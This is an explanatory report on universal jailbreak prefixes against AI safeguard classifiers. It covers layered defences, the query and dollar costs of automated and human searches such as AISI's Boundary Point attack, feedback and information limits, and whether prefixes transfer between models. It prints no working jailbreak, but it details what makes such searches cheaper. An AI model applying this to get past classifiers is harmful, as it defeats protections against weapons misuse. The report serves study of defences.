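# Universal jailbreak prefixes: what they cost to find and why they often fail on other developers' models

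## What a universal jailbreak prefix is

A universal jailbreak prefix is a single string of text that gets many different harmful requests past an AI model's safeguards when placed in front of them. A jailbreak is any prompt that makes a model produce output its developer has tried to block. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers worry in particular about requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

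A universal jailbreak prefix is one kind of universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as any prompting approach that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. This definition also covers role-play scripts such as "Do Anything Now", which tell the model to adopt a persona at odds with its safety rules. A prefix differs from these scripts because it is fixed text, so a computer program can search for it and anyone who has it can paste it.

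### The layers of a deployed safeguard

Suppose someone asks a commercial chatbot for help in making a chemical weapon. Several barriers stand between that request and a useful answer.

One defense is refusal training, which makes the main model itself decline harmful requests. Determined people can get past it fairly easily when it is used on its own. Sharma and colleagues ran a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons against a model without further protection, and it refused 14% of them. With classifiers added, the system refused over 95%.

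A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads the input, the output or both and blocks what it judges harmful. Anthropic's 2025 design used two, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The input classifier read the user's prompt. The output classifier read the answer as the main model wrote it, scored it at every token (a word or piece of a word), and cut the answer off once the score crossed a threshold. Sharma and colleagues compare this design to slices of Swiss cheese, because each slice has holes but an attack has to find a path through all of them. Software bugs can also let an attack through. One report in their tests looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

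Anthropic has since changed the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. The newer system therefore judges the answer together with the prompt, in two stages to limit computation. A probe, which is a very small calculation on the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can flag exchanges more readily because a false alarm there leads only to a closer check, which the user doesn't notice. Describing the newest systems as an input classifier and an output classifier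 is therefore a simplification, though the user still gets either an answer or a block.

The last layer works on accounts and is slower. When a classifier decides that an interaction is harmful, it flags and blocks the interaction. The developer may also record the flag against the account, and repeated flags can eventually get the account banned. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside trained refusals and classifiers among the safeguards on its 2026 model Astra, and it treats accounts that it considers higher-risk differently. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says that this policy lets it research and mitigate jailbreaks, and admits that the policy hurts it with customers.

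These layers differ greatly in strength. The main published example of an automated search for universal prefixes comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of leading developers. The prefixes in AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* were designed only to make the classifier pass a harmful question as benign. To get round the main model's refusals, the team added a basic human-written jailbreak, and it notes that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. So most of the effort of finding a universal prefix against a well-defended system goes into getting past the classifier.

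Classifiers also cover only some subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of AISI's red team (the staff who play the attacker), Davies said that breaking a single model took roughly five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He attributed the difference to the developer's deliberate effort to defend against a narrow set of requests. Because a model can be well defended on pathogens and poorly defended on almost everything else, a claim about how hard it is to jailbreak needs to name the subject.

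### Universality and transfer

"Universal" means that the prefix works across requests on one system, not that it works on every model. Success on a model that the attacker did not optimise against is called transfer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that an attack may have either property, both or neither. A grid shows the four cases.

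| | The model the attacker searched against | Another developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| **The requests used in the search** | The minimum for any successful attack | Transfer without universality |
| **Other harmful requests** | Universality | Universality and transfer together |

Moving down the grid tests how similarly one classifier treats different harmful requests, while moving right tests how similar two developers' safeguards are. A prefix that does well on the first test may not do well on the second. AISI's results fill in the left-hand column. It ran separate searches against Anthropic's classifiers and the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. Each search used a small number of questions, and the resulting prefixes also worked on harmful questions the search had not used.

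Universality is a matter of degree, and studies set different thresholds for it. Sharma and colleagues required a jailbreak to work on the vast majority of queries in a domain, while Cunningham and colleagues restate the definition with only a majority. In practice, their tests were stricter than either definition. The 2025 study paid outside participants to get answers to ten questions about weapons. Full success meant getting all ten answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody achieved it. The 2026 study used eight questions and added a lower category, "high-risk vulnerability", for attacks that got answers to more than five. Results also depend on who does the testing. For one intermediate version of the system, participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

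Narrow jailbreaks are at the other end of the scale. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, whereas a universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had a great deal at stake in the incident, although it also reports that US government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

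In its December 2025 trends report, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the expert time needed to find them was rising for some models and categories. Six months later, Anthropic stated that no tester, including AISI, had yet found one for Fable 5, but that somebody probably would. The two statements are compatible, since a system can resist attacks for its first few weeks and fail later. Together, they suggest that the interesting question is how much effort a universal jailbreak takes to find, not whether one exists.

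### What the attacker can see

The effort needed to find a prefix depends heavily on how much the system reveals. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can calculate directly how each change to the input affects the model's internal scores. An attacker with black-box access sees only what the system returns. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the system returns a confidence value along with its decision, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only the decision.

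An attacker who can see the classifier's scores has a large advantage over one who sees only its decisions. Suppose a change to the prefix lowers the classifier's confidence that a request is harmful from 99% to 97%. The request is still blocked, so only the attacker who sees scores can tell that the change helped.

An outsider attacking a commercial service is usually in the second position. The weights are on the developer's servers, and the classifier is a separate system that users don't interact with directly and whose score they can't see. According to AISI, an attacker usually learns only whether the classifier flagged each input, and this limit alone defeats most earlier attack algorithms. When a request gets through, the attacker also sees the main model's answer, but the answer doesn't show how close the classifier came to blocking the request. Some of these restrictions are deliberate.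 NIST lists limiting how much information a model returns and how many queries a user can make among the defences available to developers, though both get in the way of legitimate users.

A prefix adds little on open-weight models, which anyone can download, because, as Davies points out, whoever holds the weights can strip out the refusal training. But an attacker can use an open-weight model as a surrogate, searching for a prefix on it and then trying the result on the real target. The attacker has full information about the surrogate and no developer is watching, but the method works only if the prefix transfers to the target.

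### Search and reuse

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because of what a person without scientific training would need from a model to do something dangerous. The model's answers have to be specific, and they have to be reliable because a non-expert can't check them. The model also has to help with nearly every step, because failure at one step can ruin a complex process. A jailbreak that works once, on one question, doesn't meet any of these needs very well.

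There is also a simple economic argument. Call the cost of the search S and the cost of each later use u. A universal prefix then answers n requests for S + nu. An attacker who has to make a fresh jailbreak for every request, at a cost of s each, pays ns. The prefix is cheaper once

n > S / (s − u),

provided that s is larger than u. If reuse costs almost nothing and the search costs a thousand times as much as a single-request jailbreak, the prefix pays for itself after about a thousand requests. That is a lot for one person. For a hundred people sharing the string it is ten requests each, and the people who receive it need none of the skill that went into finding it. A harmful request that s can't buy at any realistic price, because the classifier stops every one-off attempt, tilts the comparison further towards the prefix.

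Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, published in mid-2026, likewise scores how hard a technique is to obtain separately from how hard it is to turn into a working attack once obtained. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, but the same technique gets the full score if somebody posts it publicly. The difficulty of finding a technique therefore protects against attackers who must find it themselves, but does little against those who can copy it.

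The formula makes prefixes look more useful to attackers than they are in some respects. It assumes that a prefix keeps working, but a developer who learns of a jailbreak can retrain the classifier. Anthropic did so after the Amazon report, and says that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Such a patch blocks one prefix but leaves the search method intact, so the attacker has to spend S again, and n counts only the requests made before the patch. The formula also assumes that every answer is worth having. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions under two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Those jailbreaks distort the answer itself, which a prefix aimed at an input classifier need not do, so the figures show that a jailbreak can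 make answers less accurate but don't indicate how much a prefix would.

The threat from universal prefixes depends on two open questions. One is how large S is. AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries (requests sent to the target system). It is unclear whether needing that many queries would stop a capable attacker, slow one down, or only make the attack conspicuous.

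The other is how well a prefix transfers between models. If a prefix found on a weakly guarded or open model also works on a strongly guarded one, the attacker can search on the easier model, and S hardly matters. If it doesn't, the attacker needs a separate search for each developer's system. NIST writes that researchers have already demonstrated transfer, but the work it cites concerns prefixes and suffixes that make a main model comply. Whether prefixes also transfer between the classifiers that now protect those models needs separate evidence.

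## Why the search needs so many queries

A search for a universal prefix takes many queries because working prefixes are rare and a failed attempt gives the attacker little idea of what to try next. Researchers who attacked image classifiers in the late 2010s had the same problem, and they measured how much the number of queries depends on what the attacker can see.

### Rare successes

Suppose an attacker generates candidate prefixes at random, tries each one once and learns nothing from the failures. Let p be the probability that a candidate works, and E the expected number of tries up to and including the first success. The attacker always spends one try. With probability 1 − p that try fails and the attacker is back at the start, so

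E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

If each candidate has a probability p of working, an attacker needs an average of 1/p tries to find one that works. That is 1,000 tries if one candidate in a thousand works, and a billion if one in a billion does. The actual number varies widely. An attacker who makes 1/p tries still has about a 37% chance of finding nothing, and needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of success.

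*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, mentions that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, a thousand tries take about half a minute and a billion take more than a year.

The value of p depends on both the classifier and the source of the candidates, since text by somebody who has studied jailbreaks is more likely to work than random characters. Indirect evidence suggests that p is small even for skilled people. Cunningham and colleagues report that more than 1,700 hours of attempts against their system produced no single attack that drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. Those hours can't be converted into a value of p because people learn from their failures and the formula assumes that they don't.

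Requiring universality makes p smaller, but it's hard to say by how much. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of getting any given question past the classifier, and the attacker needs it to work on eight questions. If the eight outcomes were independent, the chance of all eight getting through would be 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. If a prefix that worked on one question always worked on the others, the chance would stay at 10%. Real classifiers fall somewhere between these extremes. The success of AISI's prefixes on new questions suggests that the outcomes are far from independent and that requiring universality lowers p much less than the first calculation implies.

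### What one query reveals

The 1/p formula assumes that failures carry no information. A guessing game shows how much this assumption affects the number of queries. Suppose a player has to identify one item out of a billion by asking yes-or-no questions. If each question splits the remaining items in half, 30 questions are enough, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. If each question can test only one item, the player needs about half a billion questions on average, because each "no" rules out only that item.

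Information theory measures this in bits. An answer that comes out "yes" with probability p carries, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A classifier's yes-or-no answer provides the most information, one bit on average, when both answers are equally likely. If one answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the average falls to about 0.011 bits, and at one in a billion it is about 0.00000003 bits. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* describes an attack that uses a single bit of information per query, but that bit is an upper limit, and queries to a classifier that blocks nearly everything yield far less on average.

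Other kinds of access give the attacker much more information. With gradients, one calculation shows how the classifier's score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, that is 150,528 numbers. With scores, the attacker gets one number per query and has to change the input and query again to see whether the change helped. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits.

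A written reply is harder to place on this scale. It can run to hundreds of words, and the difference between a flat refusal and a hesitant partial answer may show an attacker that the model's refusal training is starting to fail. But the reply gives no such hints about a separate classifier.

Block-or-allow feedback is also hard to optimise against. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that a classifier's internal score usually changes smoothly as the input changes, but its final decision is a step function, which is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the threshold. Most optimisation methods estimate a slope from small changes to the input. On the flat part, these changes don't alter the decision, so the estimated slope is zero and doesn't show which direction to search.

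Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to give a rule for how the number of queries needed to attack a language model depends on the information each query reveals. They treat what the attacker sees as a signal that leaks I bits per query about whether the attack succeeds. They argue that reducing the attacker's chance of failure to ε takes about log₂(1/ε)/I queries, so halving I doubles the number of queries. When the signal carries almost no information about success, the number rises to roughly 1/ε.

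In experiments on seven models with three kinds of attack, the number of queries needed was almost inversely proportional to the information leaked per query, as long as the attack adapted each query to the previous replies. When the logarithm of the query count was plotted against the logarithm of the leak, each model's average slope was between −0.97 and −1.03, close to the −1 that the theory predicts. Attacks that repeatedly paraphrased the same request showed no such relation, because they didn't use the information in the replies. The adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker could see only the answer's text, about a hundred when the attacker could also see the model's scores for each token, and a few dozen when the attacker could see the model's full reasoning.

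The formula doesn't give a strict minimum number of queries, although the paper presents a proof that it does. A single query that revealed the answer would carry one bit and be enough, yet the formula gives about seven queries for a 1% chance of error. The measured trend is better evidence, but it comes from easier targets. Kaneko and Baldwin counted a jailbreak as successful if a moderation tool flagged the reply as harmful, and they describe no separate safeguard classifier in front of the models. They also capped each attack at 2,000 queries, so their experiment could not have observed a search of several hundred thousand.

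Firmer proofs exist for simpler searches. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function when every measurement is randomly noisy. With T noisy gradients, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but with T noisy function values, which correspond to scores, no method can guarantee better than 1/√T. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 with function values. Without the noise, most of this gap disappears.

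Jamieson and colleagues also found that yes-or-no answers can be as good as noisy values. Their method only checks which of two points is lower, and its error shrinks at the same rate. A safeguard classifier's one-bit feedback is less useful, because it is the same for any two candidates that the classifier blocks. Also, nobody expects the space of possible prefixes to look like a bowl with a single lowest point.

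Poor feedback slows an attack but doesn't make it impossible. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, measured by the number of queries. An attacker with unlimited queries could learn the classifier's decision on every input, and would then know the function as exactly as someone who has the weights.

### Telling two candidates apart

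An attacker who improves a prefix step by step has to know whether each new candidate is better than the old one. A single block-or-allow answer isn't enough to tell when both candidates sometimes pass, so the attacker has to estimate each candidate's pass rate, the share of harmful requests it gets past the classifier.

Suppose the attacker tries each of two candidates on n requests, and that their true pass rates are both close to p and differ by d. Chance makes the observed pass rate of one candidate vary around its true value, with variance p(1 − p)/n. The difference between the two observed rates has twice that variance, so its standard error is

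s = √(2p(1 − p)/n).

Two conventions from statistics now fix n. At 5% significance, the attacker accepts a difference as real only if the observed gap is larger than 1.96s, which happens by luck 5% of the time when the candidates are equally good. At 80% power, the attacker detects a real difference four times out of five, and for this the true gap has to lie another 0.84s above the threshold. Setting d = (1.96 + 0.84)s and solving for n gives

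n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

For pass rates of 50% and 52%, n is about 9,800 queries per candidate, or 19,600 for the pair. A budget of 660,000 queries, the size of AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers, covers about 34 such comparisons. This calculation illustrates scale and does not reconstruct AISI's attack or any other. The next table repeats it for other differences in pass rate, with p held at 50%.

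| Difference in pass rate | Queries per candidate | Comparisons within 660,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 98 | about 3,370 |
| 10 points | 392 | about 840 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | about 210 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | about 34 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | about 8 |

The formula divides by d², so halving the difference quadruples the number of queries needed to confirm it. A search that advances by small improvements therefore needs many more queries per step than one that advances by large ones.

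Even with a cleverer analysis of the same answers, the number of queries needed would still grow with the inverse square of the gap between pass rates. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) uses a standard inequality for yes-or-no observations. Under this inequality, one answer gives at most (p − p′)²/(p′(1 − p′)) nats of information for distinguishing a pass rate of p from one of p′. For 52% and 50%, this is 0.0016 nats, or about 0.0023 bits. Each answer carries almost a full bit in total because it is close to a coin flip, but almost none of that helps show which candidate is better.

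Comparing candidates is no easier when nearly every query fails. If one candidate passes 0.1% of the time and a new one passes 0.2% of the time, the new one is twice as good, but the formula still gives about 23,500 queries for each. The classifier would block and flag all but about 70 of those 47,000 queries.

A real search could need fewer queries than these conventions require. It can make some wrong decisions and correct them later, and some changes may raise the pass rate so much that a couple of dozen queries are enough to confirm them. But an attacker who runs 34 tests on equally good candidates should expect one or two false positives at 5% significance, and any queries used to build on a false positive are wasted. Given the 9,800 figure, a total of several hundred thousand queries is unsurprising, but the figure can't be used to predict how many a given method will need.

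### The experience with image classifiers

Since the early 2010s, researchers have been able to make image classifiers mislabel pictures by making small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice. Most early methods used the classifier's gradients or scores. Deployed systems often return only a label, such as "tiger cat", so the attacker is in much the same position as someone facing a safeguard classifier that only blocks or allows.

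Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) presented the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describing it as the first effective label-only attack on classifiers of large natural images. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually moves it closer to the original. The paper compares it with two gradient-based attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, averaging over 20 images. DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations per image, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed 1,200,000 predictions and no gradients.

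This effort let the gradient-free attack produce altered images about as close to the originals as those from the gradient-based attacks. But the two gradient-based attacks also differ in effort by a factor of several hundred, although they had the same access. The choice of algorithm clearly matters a great deal too, so information doesn't explain the whole gap.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) make a cleaner comparison in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. In every attack, they tried to make the same classifier assign a particular wrong label to an image, and they varied only how much of its output they could see. They used 1,000 images for each kind of score feedback and 100 for the label-only attack.

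| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding all scores but one roughly quadrupled the number of queries needed. Hiding that last score as well multiplied it by more than 50. The team had to adapt its method to each kind of feedback, so the figures reflect the quality of three algorithms as well as the effect of hiding scores. They are still the closest thing in this literature to a controlled test.

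These counts also depend on how good a result the attacker wants. The Boundary Attack needed the 1.2 million predictions to settle on the smallest change it could find. In one example from Brendel and colleagues, about 10,000 were enough to produce an image in which people could see no trace of the animal the classifier reported. On ResNet-50, the label-only method from Cheng and colleagues took an average of 71,100 queries for a rough result and 237,342 for one with less than half the distortion. The Boundary Attack took between 123,407 and 260,797 in the same tests.

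Later label-only attacks soon needed far fewer queries. HopSkipJumpAttack, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses the labels to estimate a gradient, which lets it use answers that the Boundary Attack discarded. In one test on small images, it kept the change within a tight limit for about 70% of them after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images 32 pixels wide, it needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match white-box attacks that aimed at a particular wrong label. On larger images, it still fell short of such attacks after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries needed depends on how many dimensions the input has and how smooth the classifier's decision boundary is.

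A good part of the original 1.2 million predictions therefore reflected an inefficient method. AISI's 660,000 queries may also turn out to be more than necessary, since they are what one method needed and not a proven minimum. Attackers who see only labels are still at a disadvantage, however. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts the best score-based attacks on images at dozens of queries and label-only attacks at thousands, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also describes score-based attacks as generally stronger.

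Image results carry over to text prefixes only loosely. Three differences suggest that prefixes should be harder to find than adversarial images, though they don't show how much harder. First, an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can only swap a token for a different token, so there is no equally smooth path from a bad candidate to a good one. Second, each image search has to fool the classifier on just one picture, while a universal prefix has to work for many requests. Third, the Boundary Attack needs a starting image that the classifier already gets wrong, and random noise will usually do. A prefix search has no such starting point, because a string that carries a harmful request past the classifier is what the attacker is looking for.

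### What would lower or raise the count

Richer feedback would reduce the number of queries most, as the image figures show. A service that revealed its classifier's confidence to users, even by accident, would move attackers from the bottom row of the table towards the top.

A search also needs fewer queries when it starts from a better candidate. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) uses this approach against image classifiers, and it works regardless of the kind of feedback the target returns. For a universal prefix, a good starting candidate would be a string that partly works. Even weak transfer between models therefore matters, in part because a prefix from another system might fail on the target and still save the attacker some of the search.

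A weaker classifier raises p, which reduces the average number of queries a random search needs, 1/p. If one candidate in a million works instead of one in a billion, the search needs a thousandth as many queries. Davies described a gap of only about thirtyfold between biological misuse and less defended subjects, but those attackers were experts who were not guessing at random.

Random variation in the classifier's answers increases the number of queries needed. If 5% of answers flip at random, the observable difference between two candidates shrinks by a tenth, and each candidate needs about 12,100 queries instead of 9,800. Methods that rely on every single answer can suffer more. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) found that flips at this rate were enough to break HopSkipJumpAttack, although a version they adapted to random answers regained its performance.

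Prices make the search more expensive and rate limits make it slower, but neither changes the number of queries it needs. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-moderation service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so a million-query attack would have cost $2,400. Sending 660,000 queries takes about six hours at 1,800 requests a minute, but 46 days at ten a minute. If the developer updates the classifier during that time, the update may undo some of the progress the attacker has paid for.

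## How many queries published attacks have used

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, published in February 2026, AISI measured how many queries it took to find a universal prefix. The attack is an automated search whose only feedback is whether the classifier blocks each query. In November 2025, AISI ran it against two commercial systems that guard against biological misuse: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.

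The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers (about $0.0005 per query), and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's (about $0.0003 per query). The team also built a simple classifier by prompting GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge requests. Three runs against it finished after 25,000 to 30,000 queries each, so the commercial classifiers took roughly 20 to 30 times as many.

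The figure for each commercial system is a single total, which doesn't show how much the count would change if someone repeated the search. The three runs on GPT-4.1-nano used similar numbers of queries, but that model is a much easier target.

The number of queries also depends on the search method. Against GPT-4.1-nano, a stripped-down version of the search converged about five times more slowly, and random prefixes never converged. If the same ratio held for Anthropic's classifiers, the stripped-down version would have needed over three million queries.

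Computers can send this many queries quickly. The team reports testing GPT-5 on 6 and 7 November. If the whole search ran within those 48 hours, it averaged at least 4.6 queries a second.

### What the $330 leaves out

The $330 covers only the queries. The attack also took months of research and development, and AISI says a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The published paper omits some details of the algorithm. After watching experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper, the team concluded that an outsider would have to do substantial further research. The figure also excludes the value of accounts that the developers don't ban, which AISI had and an ordinary attacker would not.

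An attacker pays for development once, but pays for queries again with every new prefix. If development costs D and the attacker then finds k prefixes at $330 each, the average cost of a prefix is

D/k + $330.

If D is $100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, a single prefix costs $100,330, while fifty prefixes cost an average of $2,330 each. An attacker who has already spent D can replace a blocked prefix for a few hundred dollars, unless the developer changes the classifier so much that the search itself needs more work.

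The $330 figure is also for a relatively cheap model. The team chose Sonnet 4.5 because it was faster and cheaper to query than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the same classifiers.

### How well the prefixes worked

AISI tested the finished prefixes on difficult biology questions that the search had not used. It scored each answer with a rubric listing technical details that a harmful answer would contain. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%.

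| Attack | Average score | Average of the best score per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix against Anthropic's classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with further prompting | 68% | 80.4% |
| Prefix against GPT-5's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The average scores exclude empty responses, which AISI states in the paper but not in its shorter online summary. Counting them as zero would lower the averages. If 40% of attempts had returned nothing, for example, an average of 25.5% would fall to 15.3%.

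The best scores come from up to 50 attempts at each question. A single attempt took several queries when it included further prompting (follow-up requests for a fuller answer). Using a prefix therefore takes few queries compared with finding one, but somebody who wants the best answer may have to ask many times and recognise which answer is best.

The higher score on GPT-5 doesn't show that OpenAI's classifier was weaker. Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system, and AISI wrote the ones for GPT-5, which clearly broke OpenAI's rules. The prefix for Claude also had to keep the classifiers from flagging the harmful answer, not just the question.

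AISI's description of the attack as fully automated applies only to the classifier, because the team still used a human-written jailbreak to get past the main model's refusals.

Optimising a prefix on one question was enough to make it universal, at least against the simple classifier. The team took the question from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tested the prefix on the whole collection as the search went on. It worked on more and more of the other questions, including ones on unrelated topics. The paper reports similar results for the commercial classifiers, though AISI's summary refers to "a small number of questions" there. The team doesn't know why prefixes generalise so readily.

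According to AISI, Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic also knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers. OpenAI confirmed that this was the first automated attack it knew of to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written attack. In the abstract of the version for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, the team repeats its claim to be first for Anthropic's classifiers but not for OpenAI's.

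### Human attackers on Anthropic's classifiers

People have attacked the same family of classifiers by hand. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. Over seven days, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

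Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, but Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks fully universal. It called a second borderline because the attacker had to feed in parts of an answer and rework the jailbreak for several questions. In Anthropic's earlier paid programme, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a stricter prototype without finding a universal jailbreak.

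The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as attacks came in.

Participants in the challenge took over 300,000 chats to produce one universal jailbreak, and AISI's program took 660,000 queries. Those counts are surprisingly close, but the time involved is very different. The participants averaged about 81 chats an hour, and at that rate one person would need over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to send 660,000 queries.

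Cunningham and colleagues later counted the queries that paid testers sent to four generations of the classifiers. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which had to get answers to more than five of the eight questions, and universal jailbreaks, which had to get answers to all eight.

| Classifier system | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks among them | Queries per high-risk vulnerability |
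|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | about 114,000 |
| Two-stage version with a probe (newest) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 198,000 |

On the oldest system, the testers found one universal jailbreak for about every 174,000 queries, roughly a quarter of the number AISI's search used. The targets and tests differ, but these figures give no sign that the automated search uses queries more efficiently than a skilled person. A person can read the model's reply, guess why an attempt failed and try tricks that worked elsewhere. The program's advantage is that each query costs a fraction of a cent and needs no human attention. The successful testers on the oldest system reported taking 27 hours on average to find a universal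 jailbreak, and the one successful tester on its successor took 100 hours.

The counts are too small to prove that the newest system is the strongest, though it looks that way. If it were as easy to break as the oldest one, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.14 universal jailbreaks on average. Assuming discoveries occur independently, the chance of finding none would then be e^(−1.14), or about 32%. By the same calculation, the queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or fewer would be about 12%.

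### Other automated attacks

Several well-known query counts date from before 2025 and are now outdated. Most come from attacks on models whose only safeguard was refusal training, or on simple moderation tools.

The closest precedent to AISI's search is an attack on a content-moderation tool that OpenAI offered to developers. The tool scored texts for each type of harmful content. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, used those scores to search for a universal suffix, a string placed after the harmful text rather than before it. Their search took 2,000 requests of up to 32 queries each, or up to 64,000 queries. With the suffix attached, 99.2% of 554 harmful texts that the search had not used got past the tool. About a third of the full set of texts passed even without a suffix, so the suffix was responsible for only part of that 99.2%.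 A shorter suffix reached 94.8% but took 40,000 requests, or up to 1.28 million queries.

This attack had access to scores, yet it used more queries than AISI's search needed against GPT-4.1-nano with only block-or-allow answers. The experiments on image classifiers showed that more information helps when everything else stays the same, but these two attacks differ in target, method and required success rate.

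Hayase and colleagues also ran greedy coordinate gradient, a white-box method from 2023 that uses a model's gradients to improve a string of text. They allowed up to 256,000 evaluations for each target on open-weight models. The task was harder than an ordinary jailbreak because the model had to produce an exact harmful sentence. The evaluations used computing time, but they ran on the researchers' own computers, where no developer could count or block them.

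*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used random search, which makes random changes to a string and keeps those that improve a score from the model. Each request was allowed up to ten attempts of up to 10,000 steps each, a maximum of about 100,000 queries, though one attempt was usually enough. With a hand-written template, the attack succeeded on all 50 test requests against GPT-4o and on 96% of them against GPT-4 Turbo. Random search could not run on Claude models because they didn't provide the scores it needed.

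Best-of-N needs no scores and sends randomly altered versions of one request until the model gives a harmful answer. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, allowed up to 10,000 versions of each request and succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending a successful version again worked only about 20% of the time. Success therefore depends on chance in the model's reply as well as on the prompt, so the method doesn't produce a prefix that other people could reliably use.

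Their results also show how strongly a success rate depends on the budget. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 versions were enough for 41% of requests, and a hundred times as many only raised this to 78%. Hughes and colleagues fitted the relation between the success rate A and the number of versions N with the power law

−log A = aN^(−b),

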